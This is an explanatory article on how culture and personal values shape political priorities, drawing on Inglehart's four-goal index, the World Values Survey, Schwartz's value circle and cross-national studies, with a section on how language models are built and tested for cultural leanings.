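# How culture shapes political priorities, and how cultural differences affect the behaviour of AI systems

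## What culture, political priorities and language models are

Societies differ in the political goals they put first. Some give most weight to public order or economic growth, others to equality or free speech, and people within each society disagree too. Part of this variation comes from culture, the values, beliefs and practices that members of a group share and pass on. The subject now also includes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that people in particular societies wrote, companies then adjust them under particular laws, and users all over the world ask them political questions. Political scientists have used surveys to measure these differences among people since about 1970, and AI researchers have borrowed the surveys and much of the vocabulary to study the models.

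### Culture, values and priorities

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) describes culture as a way of life that a society's members learn and pass on, much of it through language. Political scientists have never agreed on one definition. *The Many Voices of Political Culture* (Wilson, 2000) reviews five approaches. Some researchers look for shared meanings in a community's myths, symbols and rituals, often by living there. Others follow the anthropologist Mary Douglas in holding that every society contains the same five rival ways of life, which differ in how tightly rules and group membership bind a person.

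Most work on AI uses a third approach, national surveys, because they produce numbers that researchers can compare with a model's answers. The drawback is that country is only a rough proxy for culture. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, the political scientists behind the best-known survey map of world values, ran into this problem in *Exploring the Unknown* (2005). To estimate how an Islamic heritage affects a country's values, they split the Nigerian and Indian samples by religion and treated the Muslim parts as separate countries.

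A value is a broad goal that a person holds across situations, such as security, tradition or equality. According to the European Social Survey (2023), someone who values obedience and honesty, for example, may apply them at work, at school, in politics and among strangers. An attitude is a narrower judgement for or against something specific, such as a fuel tax or a party leader. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist whose theory sorts values into ten basic types, makes the same distinction and adds that people use their values as standards for judging particular cases. A political priority is the goal that a person or a society puts first when political goals compete.

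Suppose two voters, Marta and Idris, both count security among their highest values. Thieves have broken into Marta's shop twice, and she wants the city to spend its spare money on police. Idris works in a factory that is about to close, and he wants the money to go to people who lose their jobs. Each may well approve of the other's proposal, but the city can afford only one, and they rank the two differently because their circumstances differ. People can therefore share a value, and even hold the same attitudes to policies, but still have different priorities.

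### Inglehart's four-goal question

Inglehart designed a survey question around exactly this kind of competition between goals. In February and March 1970, interviewers in six West European countries asked more than 10,000 people to pick the two most desirable goals from a list of four:

- keep order in the country
- give people more say in political decisions
- fight rising prices
- protect free speech

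Inglehart pointed out in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) that most respondents liked all four goals, and nearly everyone strongly favoured free speech. If interviewers had asked respondents to rate each goal, most of the ratings would have been high. Governments sometimes have to give up some of one good to get more of another, and a forced choice shows which one a respondent would protect.

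Inglehart took choosing order and stable prices as a sign of concern with economic and physical security, and called people who chose both "acquisitive". He called people who chose free speech and more say in government decisions "post-bourgeois". The standard names are now materialist and postmaterialist. "Materialist" here refers to the concern with security, not to greed or a fondness for shopping. *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007) reports that postmaterialists consume more than materialists and also like high incomes, but give income a lower priority.

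The scoring takes one step. According to the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*, two materialist choices give a score of 1, two postmaterialist choices a score of 3, and one of each a score of 2, or "mixed". Three invented respondents would come out like this:

| Respondent | First choice | Second choice | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Fight rising prices | Keep order | Materialist | 1 |
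| Ben | Protect free speech | Keep order | Mixed | 2 |
| Chloe | More say for people | Protect free speech | Postmaterialist | 3 |

It makes no difference which of the two goals is chosen first, so Ben would still score 2 if he had put order first. Four goals make six possible pairs, of which one is materialist, one postmaterialist and four mixed. The mixed class therefore includes people with somewhat different priorities. In the 1970 survey, Inglehart also asked about student demonstrations. Two groups that both count as mixed gave different answers. Averaged over the six countries, 28% of those who chose order and free speech viewed the demonstrations favourably, compared with 51% of those who chose prices and more say.

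For a whole population, researchers usually report either the average score or the percentage of postmaterialists minus the percentage of materialists. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) uses the average, where 2.0 means that the two groups are the same size. Ana, Ben and Chloe average 2.0, but so would three people who all scored the same as Ben, so a single number for a country doesn't show how divided its people are. Some of the older data also need care, because the original editions of some European survey files put people who gave no answer, or only one, into the mixed class, according to *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)*, a guide from the German social-science archive GESIS.

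Inglehart had decent evidence that the index measures something deeper than which two items people happened to tick. If people had picked at random, a third would have chosen one of the two "pure" pairs, but about half did. The choice also went with other opinions, such as views of the student demonstrations, which 16% of the materialists and 71% of the postmaterialists favoured.

The critics' best evidence comes from *Postmaterialism in world societies*, which examined 42 societies surveyed in 1990–93 using a longer version of the battery, with three sets of four goals. Someone with a real postmaterialist outlook should favour the same kind of goal in all three sets. But the correlations between the sets were close to random, and in three quarters of the countries the indexes failed minimum tests for measuring a single dimension. Inglehart replied in 2007 that a standard analysis of the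 items finds one clear dimension in almost every society tested, although economic security can be split from physical security.

The two sides disagree more about whether to call people "postmaterialists" than about how people answered. Even the critics found that the priority people gave to single goals, such as order or stable prices, fitted the conditions in their society. It seems safe to read the four-goal question as a record of what people would put first at the time of the interview. Calling someone a "postmaterialist" by conviction requires more evidence, and the case for it is stronger in the six countries surveyed in 1970 than in most of the 42.

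### The World Values Survey and its two axes

The four-goal question is now part of the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked national samples in almost 120 societies the same questions about politics, religion, family and work. Interviewers mostly visit people at home. According to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*, each sample must represent adults aged 18 and over and cover at least 95% of the country's population.

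The European Values Study, a sister project of the World Values Survey, shares a core of questions with it. Together they interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022. National teams began another wave in January 2024, which is planned to run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Tao and colleagues, like others who compare models with these surveys, used the earlier waves.

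Several hundred questions per country are hard to compare, so Inglehart and Welzel summarise them on two scales, the Inglehart–Welzel axes. They average each country's answers to ten items, then use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose averages rise and fall together across countries. The two groups they find account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on the ten items, according to a summary from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm.

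One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. It combines five survey items, which cover how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion is ever justifiable, how proud the respondent is of their nationality, respect for authority, and the qualities that children should learn at home. Societies at the traditional end stress religion, deference and family ties.

The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists five items that determine a position on it: the four-goal index, how happy respondents are, whether they have signed or might sign a petition, how acceptable they find homosexuality, and how much they trust other people. People near the survival end stress economic and physical security, while those near the self-expression end care more about quality of life, tolerance and having a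 say.

Some items correlate with their axis much more strongly than others. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect correlation), the University of Denver gives 0.91 for the importance of God on the first axis. On the second, it gives 0.86 for the four-goal index and 0.56 for trust. These figures compare countries, so they do not show that the same answers go together among individuals within a country.

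A population's position on this map also doesn't show how it ranks political goals, because only one of the ten items requires people to choose between such goals. The rest cover topics such as happiness, faith and trust. Two populations could have the same position and still disagree about free speech and public order. This matters for AI research because researchers often use distance on the map to measure how well a model matches a country.

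The names of the axes also call for caution. In 2005 Inglehart and Welzel described the second axis mainly as a move away from concern with economic and physical security, but the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as independence from kinship obligations. It also calls the worldwide drift towards the secular and self-expression ends an "emancipatory moral progression". Surveys can measure the drift, but calling it progress is a moral judgement that many of the people interviewed would reject.

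### How developers make a language model, and how people use it

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It writes by picking a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining. Developers collect a very large amount of text, such as web pages, books, news and computer code. The model predicts each next word, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual word. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual word. Suppose the text reads "the government's first duty is to keep order". If the model gave "order" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms), and if it gave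 0.5, the error is about 0.7. After each batch of text, the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. Over trillions of words, the model learns grammar, facts and what people tend to write about the duties of governments.

The result is a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind rated better. When people do the comparing, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Post-training also teaches the model which requests to refuse.

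After that the parameters normally stay fixed, while the prompt changes from one conversation to the next. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and users usually do not see it. The company behind a homework app, for instance, might tell the model to avoid party politics. The user prompt is what the user types. Many services also add web pages or documents they have looked up, which the model treats as more text to work from.

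A society's values could get in at several points along this path:

- in the text for pretraining, through who wrote it, in which languages, and what governments or developers removed
- in post-training, through the developers' rules, the people who judge the answers, and the laws that the company has to follow
- in the system prompt, through the aims of whoever runs the service
- in the user prompt, through its language and anything that users reveal about themselves, such as their country

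A model's answers alone rarely show which of these factors produced them. Tao and colleagues gave the ten survey items to several OpenAI models and found a lean towards self-expression values. They named the English prompts, unbalanced training text and the values of a development team based in the United States as possible causes. They also suspected that human feedback had made one model's answers more secular, but they could only speculate because OpenAI had published too little about its training. The causes are easier to separate when researchers change one thing at a time. They can isolate the effect of post-training by putting the same question to a base model and its post-trained version, and the effect of language by asking a single model the question in two languages, with a careful translation.

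In all such research, a model's "values" are regular patterns in its answers. If researchers ask a model the four-goal question a hundred times in varied wording and it picks order and prices ninety times, its answers are materialist under those conditions. This label describes the model's output and does not imply that the model believes anything.

The pattern also may not carry over to other tasks. People's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues caution against assuming the same of language models in everyday use. For example, a model that reliably picks free speech from the survey's list might still refuse to help a user write a protest leaflet.

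## How personal values lead to political priorities

Most research on how values affect politics uses Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. Its main claim is that some of these values are easy to pursue together, while others conflict. Researchers have used this pattern to predict which political principles people favour and which parties they vote for. The predictions work fairly well in Western Europe and less well elsewhere. In particular, people with traditional cultural views do not usually favour free-market economics as well, although both are commonly considered right-wing.

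### The circle of ten values

Schwartz, Caprara and colleagues (2014), in *Basic personal values underlie and give coherence to political values*, define each value by the goal behind it:

| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society |
| | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion |
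| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows |
| | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |

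The values form a circle in this order, with power next to security where the ends meet. A single action can often serve two neighbouring values, but rarely two values on opposite sides. This gives the theory its two main oppositions. Conservation conflicts with openness to change. For example, a daughter who leaves her parents' church to live as she likes gains independence but breaks with tradition. Self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence, because it is hard to get ahead of other people while treating their welfare as equal to one's own. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) reports that more than 300 samples from over 80 countries support the circular pattern.

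To measure the values, Schwartz and colleagues used 40 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to listen to people who are different. Respondents rated how much each person resembled them, from 1 to 6. The researchers then subtracted each respondent's average rating from their score for each value. If Marta, the shopkeeper who wanted more police, averages 4.5 overall and 5.5 on the security descriptions, her security score is +1. Someone who averages 5.5 both overall and on security scores 0. The scores show how important each value is to a person relative to their other values, much as the four-goal question does for political goals.

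### From a value to a vote

Between basic values and particular policies, the theory places core political values, which are general principles about how government or society should work. One is law and order, the principle that government should forbid disruptive activities and enforce obedience to the law. (Schwartz and his co-authors acknowledge that these principles could also be called attitudes.) In Marta's case the proposed steps would be:

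1. She ranks security above most of her other values.
2. She believes that strict policing makes people safer, so she favours law and order in general.
3. When the city proposes to hire more officers, she supports the plan.
4. At the next election, she votes for the party that promises to hire them.

Every step after the first depends on something besides her values. If the local police were known for taking bribes, the same wish for security might lead her to oppose giving them more power. She might like the plan but want the money for something more urgent. Idris, who ranks security as high as she does, wanted the same money to go to people losing their jobs. She might also dislike the rest of the party's programme, or vote for the party she has always voted for.

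### Ten values and eight political principles in 15 countries

Schwartz and colleagues tested the link between basic personal values and core political values among adults in 15 countries. The political values were law and order, traditional morality, uncritical patriotism, free enterprise, equality, civil liberties, military intervention abroad and acceptance of immigrants. If the circle of basic values is right, each political value should appeal to people who hold the basic values on one side of the circle and put off people who hold those on the other.

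Three of the countries, Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine, had been under communist rule. The researchers made separate predictions for them, on the grounds that words like "equality" may have a different meaning there. These are some of the correlations they found (a negative one means that people who ranked the value higher tended to support the principle less):

| Political principle | Security: 12 other countries | Security: post-communist | Universalism: 12 other countries | Universalism: post-communist |
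|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and order | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Traditional morality | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Military intervention | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Free enterprise | 0.16 | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Equality | −0.14 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

All 55 predicted correlations were statistically significant in the 12 other countries, and so were 43 of the 44 in the post-communist countries. With thousands of respondents, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant, so it matters more that 49 of the 55 were larger than 0.10.

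The last two rows show that people who ranked security high tended to oppose free enterprise in the formerly communist countries and to favour it in the others. For equality, the pattern was reversed. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that communist governments had justified themselves by promising economic security through equality, so people who wanted security still associated it with equality. In the other countries, conservative politicians had long described government involvement in the economy as interference in people's lives. Three formerly communist countries are too few to confirm this account, but it would explain how the same value can lead people to support opposite policies, since what a policy stands for in a society affects which values it appeals to.

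The study also compared how much of people's political views could be explained by their values and by their background (age, gender, education and income). In the 12 countries, the ten values together explained 36% of the variation in support for law and order, and background explained 10%. Across all eight principles, values explained 17% to 39% and background 3% to 10%. In the post-communist countries, values explained between 6% (free enterprise) and 30% (traditional morality), again more than background did in every case. Background added at most 3 percentage points to what values already explained. This fits the idea that age or schooling affects political views mainly through values, though a single round of interviews can't establish it.

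These percentages probably make the theory look stronger than it is. The strongest correlation in the study, 0.45, was between tradition and traditional morality, and the two measures overlap. The basic value includes respect for religion and custom, and one of the political questions is about protecting "our traditional religious and moral values". Some of the 39% for traditional morality may therefore come from asking people nearly the same thing twice. The samples were also mostly volunteers, who were better educated, richer and more urban than the population. Education and income therefore varied less, which limited how much they could explain. In Germany and Istanbul, where the samples were representative, background characteristics explained more of the variation in some principles, but values still explained much more.

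### Values and votes in 20 European countries

Votes are a harder test because they are further from the value questions and can't share their wording. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen studied 20,464 people from the 2014 round of the European Social Survey who had said which party they voted for. Political scientists had separately rated each party's positions from 0 to 10 on an economic scale, from redistribution and regulation to low taxes and free markets, and on a cultural scale, from green, alternative and liberal to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist.

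Within a country, values explained 8% of the variation in the cultural position of the parties people voted for and 4% of the variation in their economic position, beyond what age and gender explained. Both figures are far below those of the 15-country study. Some of the influence of values may be lost at each step from value to vote, but the shorter questionnaire and broader samples could also have lowered the figures. Still, 8% is a lot for a single act such as voting. In a study of more than 200 everyday behaviours, only religious ones such as praying had equally strong links with values.

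Universalism mattered most. People who ranked it high voted for parties that were both economically left and culturally liberal, which may help explain why those two positions so often go together. Voters for right-wing parties were more mixed, but they tended to rank security, conformity, tradition or power higher. The cultural results also depended on how much a party talked about cultural issues. People who valued security were clearly more likely to have chosen a traditionalist party if it made those issues central, but slightly less likely if it said little about them.

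Among people with a college degree, values explained 13% of the cultural position and 10% of the economic one, compared with 5% and 3% among everyone else. This is likely because educated voters know more about what each party stands for. However, people's vote could also shape their values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen give the example of someone who picks a party because its leader has a nice voice, hears the party talk constantly about the environment, and comes to care about nature.

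### Is there one left–right package?

In much political talk, "the right" means traditional morality plus free markets, and "the left" means the opposite of both. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) describes three views of how these positions are related. Many psychologists have held that cultural and economic conservatism go together naturally, because people who need certainty resist changes both to customs and to who is rich and who is poor. Political scientists have mostly answered that the two are linked only by politicians, who combine them to build coalitions, and by the citizens who pay attention to those politicians. The third view is that people who want security often want the protection of both traditional norms and a generous state, which makes the natural division one between protection and freedom rather than between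 left and right.

The researchers tested this with World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014, covering 229 national samples from 99 countries. They paired each of three cultural measures (abortion and homosexuality, immigration, and women's place in the workforce) with each of two economic ones (welfare and inequality, and private or state ownership of business), giving six pairs. If cultural and economic conservatism naturally went together, most correlations between them would be positive.

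For all six pairs, the average correlation was slightly negative, between −0.01 and −0.06. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly negative in 34% to 58% of countries and significantly positive in only 7% to 21%. Opposition to immigration was the cultural view that most often went with left-wing economic views. The measures were rough, some of them single questions, which pushes correlations towards zero. But this would not normally make a positive correlation negative, so the results are strong evidence against a universal left–right package. They are much weaker evidence for a universal protection–freedom package, because in a typical country someone's cultural views would barely help you predict their economic ones.

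The two kinds of conservatism were most clearly negatively related in post-communist countries, where the correlation was significantly negative in 52% to 84% of cases and hardly ever positive. Elsewhere the results were more even, with positive and negative correlations about equally common for views on abortion and homosexuality.

Halina, a hypothetical retired steelworker in southern Poland, fits the protection pattern. She goes to Mass every Sunday, thinks abortion is never justified and wants less immigration. She also wants the state to own heavy industry and narrow the gap between rich and poor, because her town did badly after the steelworks was sold. On a scale from 0 (most left-wing) to 1 (most right-wing), she might score 0.9 on culture and 0.1 on economics. Her average would be 0.5, the same as for a moderate who scores 0.5 on both. A business owner who wants legal abortion and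 low taxes could also average 0.5, but would disagree with Halina on most cultural and economic questions.

Suppose that Halina opposes abortion on religious grounds and opposes privatisation because she values economic security. She can vote for a party that would restrict abortion and privatise industry, or for one that would do neither. Her choice depends on whether she gives priority to religion or economic security. According to research that Malka and colleagues review, voters with her combination of views are common in Western Europe, but parties there have rarely offered it. Some far-right parties there have moved left on economics, apparently to win these voters over.

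Malka and his co-authors also found some support for the psychological explanation. In two waves of the survey, they combined five of Schwartz's items into a measure of the need for security and certainty. People who scored higher leaned right on culture and left on economics, and so did people with less education or income. However, the five items were only weakly correlated with one another, and the study can't establish causation.

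Political engagement works against this pattern. Among people who cared a lot about politics in developed and culturally liberal countries, cultural and economic conservatism had a slight positive correlation or none. Among other people, the correlation tended to be slightly negative. An earlier study of 51 nations, published in 2014 by the same three researchers and Michael Inzlicht, found that wanting security often went with left-wing economic views among people with little interest in politics. According to Wu and Molden (2022), in *The Moderating Role of Democratic Governance in the Association Between Personal Values*, the 2014 study also found that conservation values were most strongly linked to right-wing ideology among the most engaged people. These findings suggest that people learn from political debate which cultural and economic views go together.

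It could also explain why, in the 15-country study, people outside the post-communist countries who valued security tended to favour free enterprise. Those respondents were unusually well educated and mostly lived in countries where parties compete along left–right lines, so many of them had probably learned which positions are supposed to go together.

Wu and Molden examined whether democracy itself matters, using surveys from 60 countries conducted between 2010 and 2014. In less democratic countries, people with conservation values were less inclined to place themselves on the right and more inclined to favour a large role for the state in the economy. They propose that this is because these countries have fewer competing parties to connect values with ideologies, and because a state-run economy is often the tradition there. Someone who wants to preserve tradition may then want to preserve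 state control too.

### Wildavsky's rival account

In *Choosing Preferences by Constructing Institutions* (1987), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that preferences come from living with other people, whereas the research discussed so far starts with a person's values and traces their effect on politics. People support some ways of organising social relations and oppose others, and they judge a new issue by how it would affect the relations they support. This lets them form many opinions from very little information.

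Wildavsky built on Mary Douglas's account of four rival ways of life. In a hierarchy, everyone has a rank and duties that go with it. Egalitarians want few differences between members of a group, individualists want freedom to make their own deals, and fatalists think effort makes little difference. An egalitarian who knows almost nothing about nuclear engineering might still oppose a nuclear plant because it would put a large company and a few experts in charge.

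*A Double Security* applies the theory to American history and argues that egalitarians and individualists were allies from colonial times until the mid-1960s, because both saw the central government as a threat. Egalitarians believed that its unfair interventions were the source of inequality. Later egalitarians blame corporate capitalism instead. Their preferred way of life stayed the same, but the policies they favoured changed when they changed their minds about what threatened it.

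The two theories would make different predictions if Marta sold her shop and joined a workers' cooperative. If her values drive her politics, she should keep looking for security, and her opinions should change mainly where her circumstances have. If Wildavsky is right, and she comes to support how the cooperative is run, she should pick up its members' opinions on a wide range of subjects, including ones that don't affect her. The surveys described above can't show which prediction is right, because they collected each person's answers only once. Critics have also questioned whether Wildavsky's categories are sound. In *Political Culture and Political Preferences* (1988), a published exchange with Wildavsky, David Laitin disputed the concept of political culture on which the theory depends.

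### Moral universalism

It is fairly easy to measure how much more people care about those close to them than about strangers. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between two equally well-off people. One was closer to the respondent, such as a relative, a friend, a neighbour or someone of the same religion, and the other was a stranger from the same country. In a further question, the two were a stranger from the respondent's own country and one from anywhere in the world. Respondents could not keep any of the money.

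Universalism here means giving both people equal weight, which is narrower than Schwartz's value of the same name. In a simple version of the researchers' model, the closer person's share is

*w*(close) / [*w*(close) + *w*(stranger)],

where *w* is how much weight the respondent gives to each person's welfare. Someone who cares three times as much about a friend as about a stranger gives the friend $750. The stranger gets 25% of the money, so the universalism score is 25, and an equal split scores 50. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so the score separates impartiality from overall generosity.

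Just over a quarter of respondents always split the money equally, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Differences between countries accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores, although some of the rest is probably measurement error.

Universalists were more likely than other people to want the government to reduce inequality, help poor people abroad and protect the global environment. They were less worried about the number of immigrants in their country and less keen on a strong military. But when asked about immigrants in their own area, they did not clearly differ from other people. Priorities also varied with the type of universalism. Fairness towards strangers at home predicted support for reducing inequality, while fairness towards foreigners predicted support for helping the poor abroad.

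These effects were modest. With foreign universalism and background characteristics held constant, people who scored 50 on domestic universalism supported reducing inequality only 0.09 points more, on a four-point scale, than people who scored 0. The links were twice as strong in rich Western countries as in rich countries elsewhere, such as Japan and South Korea, and in poorer countries universalism explained very little of people's political views. Graduates were more universalist than non-graduates in rich Western countries but less universalist in low- and middle-income countries. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that worse data from poorer countries explains these differences, because universalism scores had much the same relation to age, gender and helping strangers in rich and poor countries.

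Political institutions may also shape universalism. People who had lived longer under democracy were more universalist, and the same pattern appeared among migrants. This finding is less secure than the others because the estimates were statistically significant only after a correction for the roughly 7% of respondents who seem to have mixed up the two recipients.

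## How far societies differ in their values, and how the differences change

Countries can differ by 20 to 50 percentage points in the share of people who put free speech first or think children should learn obedience. Even so, most of the variation in people's values is within countries, as Cappelen and colleagues found for universalism. Since the 1980s, countries have moved further apart on tolerance and personal freedom, mainly because rich Western countries changed faster than the rest. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such comparisons, because people in different countries may understand the survey questions differently.

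### Order, free speech and obedience

The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey covers 2017 to 2022, and a final update in April 2024 added data for India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study. These are people's first choices on Inglehart's four-goal question in Germany, from the World Values Survey (2023), and in Nigeria, from the World Values Survey (2024):

| First choice | Germany, 2017–18 | Nigeria, 2017–18 |
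|---|---|---|
| Keep order | 24.1% | 36.6% |
| More say for people | 34.5% | 24.7% |
| Fight rising prices | 6.3% | 25.6% |
| Protect free speech | 33.4% | 12.5% |

About 68% of German respondents put one of the two postmaterialist goals first, compared with 37% of Nigerians. Libyans leaned much further towards order, with 62.5% putting it first in 2021–22, soon after a civil war, according to the World Values Survey (2024).

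These are raw counts, not weighted to make the sample match the population, so differences of a few points mean little. The answers also reflect conditions at the time. Prices in Germany were rising slowly in 2017 and 2018, and more Germans might have chosen "fight rising prices" after the inflation of 2022. In Nigeria, 70% of respondents worried "very much" about a terrorist attack and 64% about a civil war, which probably helps explain why so many chose order.

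Two other questions asked people to choose between freedom and one other value. Among Nigerians, 71% chose freedom over equality, and about 71% chose security over freedom. At least 42% must have given both answers, ranking security above freedom and freedom above equality. A researcher who had asked only the first question could have described Nigerians as strongly in favour of freedom, while one who had asked only the second could have described them as quite willing to give it up.

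Differences in attitudes to authority can be even larger. The World Values Survey shows people a list of 11 qualities that children might learn at home and asks them to pick up to five. King's College London (2023) compared the answers in 24 countries that together have almost half the world's population. Only 3% of people in Japan and 12% in the UK picked obedience, compared with 56% in Egypt, 57% in Mexico and 58% in Nigeria. The share was 43% in Brazil (World Values Survey, 2023) and 63% in Nicaragua (World Values Survey, 2024).

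British and Nigerian parents differ in some of what they want, but not in everything. As expected, more people chose independence in the UK (53%) than in Nigeria (31%), but these were also the two countries where the fewest people chose a feeling of responsibility. The comparison mixes years, since the surveys that King's College London used date from 2017 in Russia and the United States to 2022 in the UK.

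### Variation between and within countries

Averages can make countries look more uniform than they are. Order was the most common first choice in Nigeria, but 63% of Nigerians did not choose it first.

Leaving out people who gave no answer, the figures above imply that two randomly chosen Germans would make different first choices 70% of the time, and two randomly chosen Nigerians 72% of the time. A German and a Nigerian would differ only slightly more often, 76% of the time.

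The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The between-country part measures how far country averages are from the overall average, and the within-country part measures how far individuals' answers are from their own country's average. The ICC is 0 when all countries have the same average, and 1 when everyone within a country gives the same answer and answers differ only between countries.

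Because variance uses squared distances, a small ICC can go with a noticeable gap between countries. Suppose the ICC is 0.10. The standard deviation between countries is then √0.10, or about 0.32, of the total standard deviation. If two countries differ by that amount and answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher country will score above a random person from the lower one about 59% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if the countries had the same average.

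The same arithmetic applies to the survey questions. In a group with equal numbers of Germans and Nigerians, the 21-point gap on free speech accounts for only about 6% of the variation in who put it first. Even the 55-point gap between Japan and Nigeria on obedience accounts for only 36%.

However, a difference between societies can still matter politically when the ICC is low. Elections depend on how many people hold a view, and a party can more easily build a campaign around free speech where a third of voters put it first than where an eighth do.

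### Which areas of life vary most

Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated ICCs across most of the World Values Survey questionnaire. Their full dataset covers 147,260 people in 88 countries, but because so many of those countries are European, they based their main results on a smaller set of 87,882 people in 59 countries. The smaller set also let them use 243 questions instead of 139.

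They had 20 people sort the questions into topics and then averaged the ICCs within each topic:

| Topic | Average share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Views on economic policy vary mostly within countries. Where someone lives matters far more for views on sexuality and religion, but most of the variation in these is also within countries. No intraclass correlation in the study, which measures the share of variation that lies between countries, exceeded 50%. The importance of family hardly varied between countries. In Nigeria, for example, 98.5% of people called it very important.

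The topics ranked in much the same order when the researchers grouped people by town, region or seven large cultural zones instead of by country. The order depended more on which countries they included. Results from the smaller and larger datasets had a correlation of only 0.60, so the exact percentages cannot be assumed to hold for humanity as a whole.

Averaging also hides large differences within a topic. The qualities that people want in children had an average ICC below 10%, making them one of the least variable topics, even though obedience ranges from 3% to 58% in the countries above. An ICC also cannot show why countries differ. People may report more corruption in one country simply because there is more of it.

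### Inglehart's account of change

Inglehart's theory of how values change starts from the idea that people give most weight to what is in short supply. Those who have gone hungry or lived through a war therefore tend to put stable prices and order first. People who have always had enough to eat can take that for granted and care more about free speech or having a say in government.

Inglehart added that people form their basic values mostly before adulthood and change them only slowly afterwards, so values do not simply rise and fall with the economy. Someone who grew up poor may go on worrying about prices long after becoming financially comfortable. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, decades after living conditions improve.

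A country's values can change even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if a country has three generations of equal size, and 10% of the oldest, 20% of the middle and 30% of the youngest are postmaterialists, the national figure is 20%. Twenty-five years later, the oldest generation has died, and a new one has grown up in which 40% are postmaterialists. The national figure is now 30%.

The 1970 survey fitted this pattern. Materialists greatly outnumbered postmaterialists among the oldest respondents, while the two groups were about the same size among the youngest. But a single survey could not rule out the possibility that people become more materialist as they age. In *Changing Values among Western Publics*, Inglehart followed groups of people born in the same years through surveys up to 2006. The groups moved towards materialism when inflation was high and back when it fell, but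 they did not become steadily more materialist with age. This is good evidence for generational change in the West European countries studied, where living standards had risen quickly after 1945.

It is harder to tell whether the theory holds elsewhere. The theory implies that countries that become rich and safe should eventually move in the same direction, but the gap between countries could still widen for a long time, because those that became rich first would also change first.

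### Countries have moved apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether national values have become more alike. They used 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all seven waves between 1981 and 2022, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They put every question on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average in each wave, and measured how widely the averages were spread, since a growing spread would mean that countries were diverging.

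The spread tended to grow for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance and personal freedom. Between the first and last waves, it increased by 141% for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Answers to questions that mainly separate religious from secular societies did not diverge faster than answers to other questions.

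Australia and Pakistan show how this happened:

| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose obedience for children | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Australia and Pakistan started with similar views on obedience and moved in opposite directions. They were already far apart on divorce, and the gap grew because Australians' views changed a lot and Pakistanis' hardly did. Average acceptance of these freedoms rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

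The set of countries in the survey changed over time, which could have produced a false trend. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not clearly diverge further in the 2010s. The divergence is therefore probably real, but much of it seems to have happened before about 2010.

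The results only partly support Inglehart. In every wave, countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values. But among European countries the richer ones had the most distinctive values, while in Asia and Africa there was no clear link between income and distinctiveness. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On the 0–1 scale, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Inglehart would predict, but the gap between them grew by half.

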